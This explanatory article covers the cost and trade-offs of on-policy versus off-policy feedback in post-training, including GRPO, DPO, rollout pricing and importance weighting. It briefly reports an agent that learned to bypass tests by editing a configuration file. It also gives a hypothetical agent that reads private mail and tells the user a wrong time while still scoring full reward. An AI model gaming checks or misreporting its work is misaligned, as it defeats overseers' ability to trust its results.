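# The cost of on-policy feedback when a model's outputs are slow or expensive to sample

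## On-policy, off-policy and synthetic feedback

Developers build an AI model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, images or other recordings. In post-training, developers change how the model behaves, and much of this work uses feedback. The model produces outputs, a person or a program judges them, and a training algorithm makes the outputs that were judged good more likely. Alignment is the part of this work that aims to make the model do what people want without causing harm.

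Feedback is on-policy when it concerns outputs from the current version of the model. Short written answers are quick and inexpensive to produce, so a developer can generate and judge a thousand of them before each change to the model. Each video, robot trial, hours-long agent task or laboratory experiment takes far more time or money. Developers in those fields often train instead on old recordings, another model's work, examples that people wrote, or the predictions of a learned judge or simulator. The quality and safety of the resulting systems depend on which part of on-policy feedback is replaced and what replaces it.

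An agent is a language model that can call software tools. For example, an agent might be asked to book half an hour with two colleagues this week without changing their existing appointments. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), a paper on improving agents' prompts, describes a very similar agent, which reads the brief, looks up the participants' calendars, stops with a note if there is a clash or the list of participants is empty, and otherwise books the slot.

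### Policy, rollout and reward

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model fits this definition directly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of an answer *y* to a request *x* as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *y_t* is the token (a word or piece of a word) at position *t*, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the situation in which the model takes it.

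The meeting agent's attempt contains more than the model's own words, because the calendar software replies. One complete attempt, with all its actions and observations, is a rollout, or trajectory. In Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from stored data, the probability of a rollout τ is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

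Here *d*₀ covers the starting situation, π is the model's choice of action and *T* is the world's response. Training adjusts only π, but sampling a rollout also requires *T*, so feedback is slow when the world responds slowly, however fast the model is. Calendar software responds at once, but a robot arm takes time to move and an experiment takes time to run. With video, the delay comes from π itself. Most image and video generators start from noise and remove it step by step, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) puts the number of steps at dozens to hundreds for a single image.

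The reward is a number that scores the rollout, and for office tasks a program can often compute it. NVIDIA's *About Workplace Assistant* describes a training environment with simulated email, calendar and customer records, in which an agent can make up to six tool calls per task. The checking program replays the agent's calls in one fresh copy of the databases and a reference solution in another. The reward is 1 if the two copies end up the same and 0 otherwise.

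No program can check whether the invitation was tactful, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts people's verdicts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual method, which starts from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The method assumes that the chance of preferring answer *A* to answer *B* is σ(*r_A* − *r_B*), where *r* is the reward model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

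### One round of on-policy training

Suppose the developer runs the current model eight times on the meeting request. The model picks its tokens with some randomness, so the attempts differ.

Sampling and execution alternate. In NVIDIA's *Resources Server Implementation*, the model emits a tool call, the server executes it and returns the result, and the model continues with that result in its context. Each rollout has its own copy of the databases, so one attempt's booking cannot block another's. When a rollout ends, the checker evaluates it. Suppose two of the eight rollouts booked a permitted slot, while the rest booked over an appointment or never finished.

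The training algorithm then updates the model by raising the probability of the actions in the two good rollouts and lowering it for the other six. The developer then discards all eight, because they came from the old policy and the next update requires an estimate of how the new one behaves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, followed this pattern for mathematics problems, with 64 sampled answers per question and a single update after each sampling stage. Discarding 64 samples matters much more when they are robot trials than when they are text answers.

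### Three formulas, and who produces the data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given examples. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative log-likelihood of the example:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the meeting agent, *y* might be the calls an experienced assistant made when handling the same request. The formula has no reward and no bad example to move away from. The data usually comes from people or a stronger model. A model can learn something from a single good trajectory. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training environments, report this as a reason to choose SFT where good runs are easy to obtain but a reliable grader is not.

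GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, works on a group of *G* rollouts of the same task. Each rollout gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The model being trained generates the rollouts. If two of eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, but several later variants do not.

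If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such a unanimous group as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the model's success rate on the task and *G* is the number of rollouts. At a 5% success rate and eight rollouts, that is about 66%. They found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous across about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates.

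Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs, a preferred output *y_w* and a rejected one *y_l*:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, so *h*(*y*) is positive when training has made the output *y* more probable. The loss falls as *h* rises for the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from the goal of earning a high reward without drifting far from the reference. The ideal policy for that goal is the reference policy with each output reweighted by exp(*r*/β). Solving for *r* gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for both outputs and cancels when they are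 compared. The model's own probabilities therefore replace a separate reward model, and training needs no new samples.

In the meeting example, *y_w* could be a rollout that found a free slot and *y_l* one that double-booked a colleague. In the original recipe, the reference model generated both outputs and people chose between them. Rafailov and colleagues expected that many users would prefer to use a public dataset comparing outputs from some other model. They advise those users to fit the reference model to the preferred answers first, to narrow the mismatch between it and the model that generated the data.

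People often call SFT and DPO off-policy methods and GRPO an on-policy one. This fairly describes common practice, but of the three formulas, only GRPO's does much to determine where the training responses come from. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) samples answers from the current model, filters them and trains on those it keeps with the ordinary log-likelihood loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) run DPO on fresh samples. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare two training procedures that use the same loss and differ only in which model generated the responses.

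### The scale from on-policy to off-policy

A piece of training data can have any probability under the current model, so on-policy and off-policy are better seen as the ends of a scale.

Samples are most on-policy when the model has produced them since its last update. Large training systems generate and update at the same time, so a rollout may be a few updates old by the time it is used. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes training a reasoning model with a system that sends new parameters to the generating machines mid-answer, which keeps the data close to on-policy. A developer can also correct for staleness by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it. This works while the two models are similar, but when they differ a lot, a few samples get very large weights and make the gradient estimate erratic,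 so most algorithms cap the ratio.

Stretch the delay far enough and the samples all date from before training. Lanchantin and colleagues treat this as a single dial, the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. They set it to 1, to several values between 5 and 100, and to infinity, which is standard DPO. (The intermediate settings did about as well as constant refreshing, and infinity did clearly worse.)

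Then comes text that the model has reworded. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had a model attempt about 48,000 mathematics problems and kept a correct solution of its own where it found one. Where it found none, they showed it the reference solution and asked it to solve the problem again in its own way. Only if that failed too did they fall back on the reference text. They also measured how probable the model found each kind of text, as a log-probability, where a number closer to zero means more probable. For the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the averages were:

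| Problems | Reference solution | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Solved unaided (28,752) | −184 | −83 (the model's own solution) |
| Solved after reading the reference (11,620) | −281 | −259 (the retold solution) |
| Not solved (7,634) | −296 | none |

The rows differ in problem difficulty, so comparisons are fair only within a row. Retelling closed a gap of about 21 units, compared with 101 for the model's own solutions. Retold text is therefore much closer to the reference than the phrase "in its own words" suggests. The model wrote it after seeing the answer, and would seldom have written the same thing from the question alone.

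Another model's outputs are further off-policy. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, DPO gained much less from preference pairs generated by a different model than from the model's own outputs. Human demonstrations are usually the furthest off-policy, though a colleague's brief list of tool calls may be more probable under the meeting agent's policy than an unrelated model's long-winded rollout.

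### Three distinctions that often blur

*On-policy* and *off-policy* describe which policy produced the trajectory, while *online* and *offline* describe whether new data keep arriving during training. Training with a replay buffer, a classic arrangement that Levine and colleagues describe, is online because the learner keeps gathering experience, but off-policy because each update draws on everything gathered so far, most of it from older policies. Writers on language models tend to use these terms more loosely. Tang and colleagues, for example, use "online" to mean that the current policy generates the responses, which is on-policy sampling.

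Data are *synthetic* if a model wrote or simulated them, and *real* if they come from people and the physical world. Synthetic data can be on-policy, and treating them as a kind of off-policy data causes much confusion. NVIDIA's *Generating Training Data* describes a pipeline in which a language model writes the office requests and an agent running in the environment produces the rollouts for training. When that agent is the model being trained, the data are both synthetic and on-policy.

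| Data for the meeting agent | Who produced it | Arrival | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own new rollouts in a simulated office | on-policy | online | synthetic |
| Its own new rollouts in a company's live calendar | on-policy | online | model's actions, real replies |
| A larger model's rollouts, with new ones every day | off-policy | online | synthetic |
| Rollouts it produced before training began | off-policy after the first update | offline | synthetic |
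| A human assistant's bookings from last year | off-policy | offline | real |

### What alignment means in each domain

None of these terms settles what the judge should reward, and that differs by domain.

An aligned agent follows its user's intent and stays within the limits the user has set. Intent can be hard to infer from a request. *PEARL* (2026) trains a calendar assistant that must accept one of several overlapping events and reject the others. The assistant succeeds only if the finished calendar fits preferences it had to infer. In Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment described in an OECD catalogue, agents succeeded on roughly 90% of explicit requests and around 40% of ambiguous ones. More than half of the failures came from malformed tool calls, so misread intent does not explain the whole drop. Violations of the user's limits can also go undetected. NVIDIA's checker compares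 only the records that tools can change and ignores the agent's written replies. An agent that opened a colleague's private mail, booked the right slot and then told the user the wrong time would still earn a reward of 1.

A video generator is aligned when people judge its output harmless and faithful to the request. Because this depends on human judgement, training nearly always uses a reward model. Liu and colleagues warn that visual reward models are especially prone to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the picture looks worse to people.

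An aligned robot does its task without damaging people, objects or itself. On-policy training can cause such damage because each trial puts an unfinished policy in charge of a real machine. Levine and colleagues include both danger and expense among their reasons for learning from stored data, and give driving and healthcare as examples.

In science, the goal is a design, such as a molecule or material, that meets the real specification. A post on NVIDIA's developer blog describes agents that run experiments and receive rewards for verified scientific metrics. A metric that is practical to compute thousands of times is often an approximation, and a molecule that binds well in a quick simulation may do nothing in a test tube. The trusted measurement, or oracle, determines whether a design succeeds, and it is usually the slowest to obtain.

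## What a round of on-policy feedback costs

Few agents can get feedback as cheaply as the meeting agent, with its short rollouts, instant software and automatic checker. Most tasks lack at least one of these advantages. The cost of using a task for one round of training is roughly

$$C = G\,(c_{\text{gen}} + c_{\text{exec}} + c_{\text{judge}}) + c_{\text{update}} + \frac{c_{\text{make}}}{n}$$

*G* is again the group size. Each rollout needs generation (computing the model's output), execution (running the software, robot or experiment that responds) and a judgement. The developer then pays for the update to the model. Making the task is a one-off expense, spread over the *n* times that developers use it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) has a similar formula for the rollouts alone, with a price per token and a delay per tool call,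 multiplied by the group size.

For language-model agents, sampling rollouts usually takes most of the training time. Sampling took about 95% of the elapsed time in the *Selective Rollout* (2026) runs on ALFWorld, a text-based household game. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *ROSE* that it took over 70% of the time in their own agent training.

### Shared costs, unshared costs and waiting

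Generating several rollouts at once can reduce the GPU time needed per token. A GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, but it can use one read for many rollouts. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) measured the saving by replaying coding rollouts on a model with 125 billion parameters. Each GPU generated 715 tokens a second with 7 rollouts and 1,091 with 26, so each token took about a third less GPU time. With 35 rollouts, the rate dropped to 788, probably because the rollouts' histories had filled the GPU's memory.

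Execution allows much less sharing. A coding agent needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files, and it keeps that sandbox while the model is generating. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's service for supplying sandboxes, which created 3.13 million of them for 122 training runs in two weeks of October. In a sample of those runs, the sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the model's next action, but their estimated cost was only 1.7–4.0% of the cost of the GPUs. A robot arm can't be shared either, and ten thousand of them would be expensive.

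A cheap step can take long enough to hold up an expensive one, and the developer still pays for the GPUs that sit idle. In three of Amazon's four groups of runs, the GPUs that update the model spent 65–78% of their time waiting for rollouts. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) measured waits of 30–74% when they trained coding agents on open models. Much of this waiting is for the slowest rollouts. Gao and colleagues found that three quarters of the rollouts in a batch finished within 30% of the time the whole batch took.

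Some rollouts also go to waste. In one run, Chen and colleagues launched more rollouts than they needed, to avoid waiting for the slowest, and discarded 60% of them. In another run, the tasks were too easy. On average, the model succeeded on every attempt for 55% of the problems, and those groups had no effect on training. When only 45% of groups are informative, each informative group costs about 2.2 times what the formula gives.

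### The overhead of running coding agents

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the execution term separately. They ran fixed sequences of commands, without a model, on four kinds of host: a single container, a hosted sandbox, containers under the cluster manager Kubernetes, and a cloud virtual machine. The time to get a fresh environment working varied by a factor of up to 110 between hosts. The gap shrank to a factor of about 1.9 on a realistic task, in which the script cloned a repository, applied a patch and ran tests.

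A rollout of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest host and 42.5 on the slowest. Over a million rollouts, the difference comes to 5,316 worker-hours. Employees of Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, wrote the paper. Even at a dollar per worker-hour, the difference adds only about half a cent to each rollout.

The overhead matters more for the delay it causes. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 training steps to find out which part of a rollout the trainer was waiting for. Getting a sandbox for the agent took at most 0.9% of the step time, and getting a fresh one for grading took 4.5–6.8%. Running the tests took 8–11%, or 38% when each solution was run through two test suites. So even automatic judging delayed training more than getting the sandboxes did. *LEGO-RL* (2026), another system for training coding agents, showed a similar pattern. The agent's own work took up most of a trial,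 while setup and verification were short on average but occasionally very slow.

Developers can recover some of this time, though it isn't always worth it. Amazon's team kept grading sandboxes ready in advance, which cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but raised the processor time it had to reserve to 2.46 times the previous level. In three pairs of training runs, the team did not establish that training became faster once it was under way.

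### Mechanize's estimate

Sandboxes cost so little that the compute bill for an agent task depends mainly on generation. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimated this bill for a frontier model in August 2025. The three work at Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI laboratories.

One team estimated the cost of a rollout from the length of its transcript. A task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, took about 20,000 tokens, and the newer training tasks they had seen took about 100,000. Transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, xAI's rate for Grok 4 output, one rollout costs $7.50. A group of 64 rollouts, the size they say was used to train DeepSeek-R1, costs $480, and using the task five times costs $2,400.

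Mechanize argued that laboratories should pay more for tasks because compute and tasks are complements. A developer who spends $2,400 running a $100 task probably wastes most of that money on a poor training signal. The company predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. It sells such tasks, and a high compute figure makes them look like better value, so each input to that figure is worth checking.

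The group size looks high. Chen and colleagues describe 8 or 16 as typical, and mention 64 for difficult work such as writing low-level GPU code. A group of 16 would cut the estimate to $120 per use, or $600 for five uses.

Transcripts have become longer, but pricing every token as output can greatly exaggerate their cost. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's largest model on software projects that took 700,000 tokens per rollout, counting the agent's context again each time the model read it. Re-reading is cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $40 per million output tokens, $8 per million for new input and $0.20 per million for input stored from an earlier call. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same output and new-input prices for OpenAI's rival model. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic's model read 28.3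 billion tokens and wrote 275 million across nine benchmarks. The reading would cost $1.1 million at the output price, and less than $6,000 if all of it came from storage.

The table below repeats the calculation for late 2026, using Fable's prices and 700,000 tokens. The "mixed" rows assume that 10% of the tokens are output, 10% are new input and 80% come from storage. The actual mix varies a lot between tasks.

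| Assumptions | One rollout | One group | Five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's original, group of 64 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| Late 2026, all tokens priced as output, group of 64 | $28.00 | $1,792 | $8,960 |
| Late 2026, mixed tokens, group of 64 | $3.47 | $222 | $1,111 |
| Late 2026, mixed tokens, group of 16 | $3.47 | $56 | $278 |
| The same at half price | $1.74 | $28 | $139 |

The last row reflects a discount for batch processing, which is half price on Anthropic's rate card for its slightly older 5.1 models and is meant for work that doesn't need an immediate answer. Training rollouts can often wait a little too, so the standard price is a poor guide to what they cost the developer.

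Erdil and colleagues defended the list price as an opportunity cost, since a developer who uses a GPU for training can't sell the output it would otherwise produce. This holds only if there is a customer for that output. Providers install enough GPUs for peak demand, so many are partly idle at other times. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic on eight GPUs, the GPUs used an average of 18.9% of their computing capacity. The test covered only one trace and one small model, and a company that is short of GPUs would have less idle capacity.

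A developer's cost can be calculated directly from Yao and He's run, in which a round of 1,024 usable rollouts took 22.4 minutes on 32 GPUs, including the update. That is about 0.012 GPU-hours per rollout, or 6 cents at an assumed rent of $5 per GPU-hour. A frontier model on a long task would cost far more, because their model uses only 6 billion of its parameters for each token and generated roughly 22,000 tokens per rollout.

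An estimate on Redwood Research's blog was lower than Mechanize's, at $0.10 to $1 for a long rollout and $10 to $1,000 for a task with 100 to 1,000 rollouts. A reader objected that 100 updates with 100 rollouts each would require 10,000 rollouts, but that is the total for a whole run, which normally covers many tasks.

The best evidence for Mechanize's estimate is Artificial Analysis's report that Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, cost $26.54 per benchmark task. At that price, five sets of sixteen rollouts would cost about $2,120, close to the original figure despite the smaller group. Mechanize's total is therefore a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to train a top model on long tasks at list prices. It is probably higher than what a developer would itself pay, by a factor that outsiders can't determine.

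### The price of one rollout

Costs vary most for agents, because their tasks can last anywhere from minutes to weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that many coding benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task. In Epoch AI's own benchmark, MirrorCode, agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, and one run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600.

| Rollout | Date | Price | Duration | Group of 16 |
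|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task, small model on rented GPUs at an assumed $5 an hour (Yao and He) | October 2026 | $0.06 | part of a 22-minute round | $0.93 |
| Coding benchmark with a spending cap (Epoch AI) | June 2026 | $1–$10 | minutes to hours | $16–$160 |
| Benchmark task, Fable 5.2 at highest effort (Artificial Analysis) | November 2026 | $26.54 | 44 minutes | $425 |
| One of the largest MirrorCode tasks (Epoch AI) | June 2026 | $2,600 | 19 days | $41,600 |

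The MirrorCode run would be hard to use for on-policy training even if it were free. Each update requires rollouts from the model the previous update produced, so ten rounds of 19 days would take more than six months. Running more copies in parallel would make the groups larger, but each round would still take 19 days.

Robots have this problem with much shorter tasks. Suppose, in round numbers, that a trial takes five minutes, including the time an operator needs to put the objects back, and that the arm and operator together cost $50 an hour. A group of 16 trials then costs about $67, which is less than a group of long agent tasks, but it occupies the arm for 80 minutes. At that rate, one arm would take 85 hours to collect the 1,024 rollouts that Yao and He collected in 22 minutes, and only adding more arms would shorten that time.

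In laboratory science, judging the outputs is often the expensive term. If an assay costs $200 and takes three days, testing a group of 16 molecules costs $3,200, however quickly the model proposed them. With enough equipment, all 16 assays can run in parallel, but the round still takes three days. For a video generator, the execution term is close to zero.

### The price of making a task

Barber and Denain asked their 18 interviewees about the remaining term, the cost of the task itself. Several agreed on $200 to $2,000 per task in January 2026. A price of $20,000 was possible for very complex software tasks but rare. The $200 to $2,000 range is mostly below the few thousand dollars that Mechanize had predicted five months earlier, though Mechanize had allowed a year for prices to reach that level.

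The environment around the task can cost much more. Barber and Denain cite a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis of about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product as complex as Slack. Such a replica can support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 replica is used for 300 tasks, it adds about $1,000 to the cost of each task. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence.

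A group of 16 rollouts costs $425 at Fable's list price. If the developer uses a $2,000 task once, making the task costs nearly five times as much as running it. Over five uses, the cost of making it falls to $400 per use, about as much as the rollouts.

### Whether expense causes the turn to off-policy data

Expense certainly causes a mild version of it. A strictly on-policy trainer has to stop until the last rollout of the round is in, and Chen and colleagues consider this too wasteful to be practical at scale. Two of their runs accepted rollouts up to 16 updates old. Wang and colleagues give the average staleness of such a system as

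$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \varphi + \frac{\mu - 1}{2}$$

where φ is the number of extra batches of rollouts that the system keeps in progress, and μ is the number of updates it makes before it sends the new parameters to the generating machines. With one extra batch and four updates between transfers, rollouts are 2.5 updates old on average. Larger values can keep more GPUs busy, at the price of staler data.

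A small budget can also cut training short. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes runs that cost $120 to $140 each in rented computing and stopped when the money ran out, regardless of the model's performance. The runs still used on-policy training throughout.

Moving from reinforcement learning to SFT is a bigger change, and Barber and Denain did not hear the price of rollouts given as a reason for it. A founder of a company that builds environments had noticed that laboratories behind the frontier were more interested in SFT. The founder said that large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build, whereas "it's easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix". Other reasons are the lack of a reliable grader and too little variation between attempts.

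Two of these reasons are partly about expense. Yao and He started from existing open-source software and raised their model's training speed from about 395 to 4,438 tokens per second per GPU. A laboratory without engineers who can do this may pay several times as much for the same update. Too little variation also adds to the cost. The interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts. At 2%, all 16 attempts in a group fail about 72% of the time, so the developer needs 58 rollouts on average to get one group with any success, which costs about $1,540 at $26.54 per rollout. Paying an expert to demonstrate the task once could easily be cheaper.

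More computing doesn't fix an unreliable grader. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference solutions from SWE-bench Verified and found that 15 passed or failed depending on the conditions under which the tests ran. For two tasks, the tests passed even when the agent had changed nothing. One of their earlier agents had learned to bypass the tests by editing a configuration file, and more rollouts would only have given it more practice at doing so. Fixing a grader takes skilled people, and one founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations to check against reward hacking".

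Laboratories have been willing to pay for on-policy feedback when their graders work. Barber and Denain report that reinforcement learning was still the main use of the environments they asked about, and that some of the SFT data came from successful reinforcement learning rollouts. Falling prices should further weaken the argument that on-policy feedback is too expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, although developers tend to spend the savings on longer tasks.

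The case for expense is stronger for robots, because Levine and colleagues cite it explicitly. The interviews don't settle the question for language-model agents. Many of the interviewees sell environments and don't see how customers use them. One founder found it "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used them for reinforcement learning and how much for model examples. Laboratories that lean towards SFT are also likely to have both less money and fewer specialists, so we can't tell from their choice which shortage matters more.

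## What is lost and gained when training data come from elsewhere

A model trained on stored or borrowed data learns from situations that another source produced, and gets little training in the ones its own outputs will create. How much this matters depends mostly on how long the task is and how much the data differ from the model's own behaviour. The difference is sometimes an advantage, because the other source can do things that the model can't.

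### Errors that compound

Suppose the meeting agent learns by imitating a careful human assistant. The assistant never double-books anyone, so no demonstration shows a double booking or how to undo one. When the agent double-books someone, it is in a situation its training didn't cover and is likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Let *e* be the share of steps on which the imitator departs from the expert, measured in situations that the expert reaches, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the expected total cost *J* satisfies

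$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 e$$

With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 10, the extra cost is at most 1. With *T* = 100 it is at most 100, which means failing at every step. An imitator can reach that limit. If it always gets only the first step wrong, its average error is 1%, but when that mistake is fatal, all 100 steps count as failures. Errors spread evenly over the task do less damage. If every step carries a 1% risk of a fatal mistake, the imitator fails about 37 of the 100 steps on average. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a second mistake can cancel the first, where the expected number of mistakes is about 29.

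Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with ordinary imitation. The developer then runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again on all of it. The aim is a low error rate *e* in situations that the learner itself reaches. A learner that achieves this satisfies

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T e$$

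where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If *u* is 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 1 instead of 100. A double booking that takes two more tool calls to fix has a small *u*, however long the task. But if nobody can undo the mistake, as when a robot drops a glass, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than the one for plain imitation.

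DAgger needs no grader, but the unfinished policy still has to act in the environment, and an expert has to label the states it visits. The number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to *uT*.

### Reweighting old rollouts

The probability ratios that correct single tokens for staleness can also correct a whole rollout, if the developer multiplies them together. Each old rollout then gets a weight

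$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

so that rollouts which the new policy would produce more often count for more. The world's responses are equally probable under both policies and cancel out, so the developer doesn't need a model of the environment. A weighted average over old rollouts is then correct in expectation, provided that the old policy could have produced everything the new one does.

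How useful that average is depends on how evenly the weight is spread, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

*PipelineRL* (2025) describes the effective sample size as the number of fresh samples that would be as useful as the *n* reweighted ones. It equals *n* if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if one rollout has almost all the weight.

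Because the weight is a product, its variance grows exponentially with the length of the rollout. Suppose the ratios at different steps are independent and each squared ratio averages 1.05. This is a small shift, about what happens when a model that was torn evenly between two actions comes to prefer one of them by 61% to 39%. Then 𝔼[*w*²] is 1.05 to the power *T*, and 1,000 old rollouts are worth:

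| Steps per rollout | Equivalent number of fresh rollouts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 614 |
| 50 | 87 |
| 100 | 8 |

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that when off-policy estimates multiply probability ratios along a path, their error can, in the worst case, grow as 2 to the power of the number of steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem and proposed instead comparing how often each state is visited by the policy being evaluated and by the one that generated the data. This helps when many paths lead to the same state, but it doesn't help much with text, where the state is everything written so far and only one path leads to it.

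Real language models can differ by far more than a ratio of 1.05 per step suggests. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a model's first-turn and second-turn policies on competition mathematics. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities averaged 0.13 per token but 142 per answer, which corresponds to a ratio with 62 digits.

GRPO weights each token only by its own ratio, which is the token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), this keeps the variance low but leaves out the correction for how likely the new model is to have produced the text before that token. Capping extreme ratios introduces a further bias.

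Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such corrections recover. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training and 46.5% after 40 updates on fresh samples. When all the samples came from the starting model, with no correction, accuracy fell to 0.2%. Capped per-token ratios raised it to 20.9%, and a second correction to 32.0%. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the per-token correction began to fail at the eleventh update, when the effective sample size fell below half the batch. Li and colleagues suggest refreshing the sampling model at that point. The test set had only 64 puzzles, but the differences are large.

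### Outputs that the data never contain

Reweighting the data cannot correct for an output that is missing from it. This is the problem of coverage, and it is easiest to see in DPO. Suppose the stored pairs compare only two ways of handling a meeting request, booking a free slot and double-booking a colleague, and the ideal policy would choose them 90% and 10% of the time. A policy that chooses them 81% and 9% of the time has the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is unchanged. The remaining 10% can go to any other output, including deleting a colleague's appointment to make room.

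Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned an example of this kind into a proof. DPO can guarantee a good policy only under global coverage, which requires a constant *C* such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every request, every output and every policy that training might produce. In effect, the reference model must give every possible output some minimum probability. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs this only for policies close to the reference, as long as the reward model's scores have a limit. It samples from the current policy during training and penalises drift from the reference, so if the agent starts to delete appointments, some deletions will turn up among the samples and count against it.

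The drift penalty requires new outputs but no new judgements. Song and colleagues used this to build a hybrid called HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and the drift penalty to new, unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, and it drifted less. Standard reinforcement learning still won more often than HyPO. The cost formula for HyPO includes generation but not judging, so the method would suit laboratory work, where assays are expensive, better than video.

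Poor coverage isn't always harmful, because models generalise. For example, suppose three answers differ only in length, and the training data contain only a preference for the medium one over the short one. Training can then make the long answer more probable, although nobody has judged it. This improves the model if the long answer is the best of the three, but otherwise it introduces an error that can't be detected from the data.

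### An early test of the explanations

In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated why online training outperformed offline training. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement, and used it to relabel public datasets on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. In the offline runs, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to score fresh outputs. Both methods therefore relied on the same labels from the large preference model.

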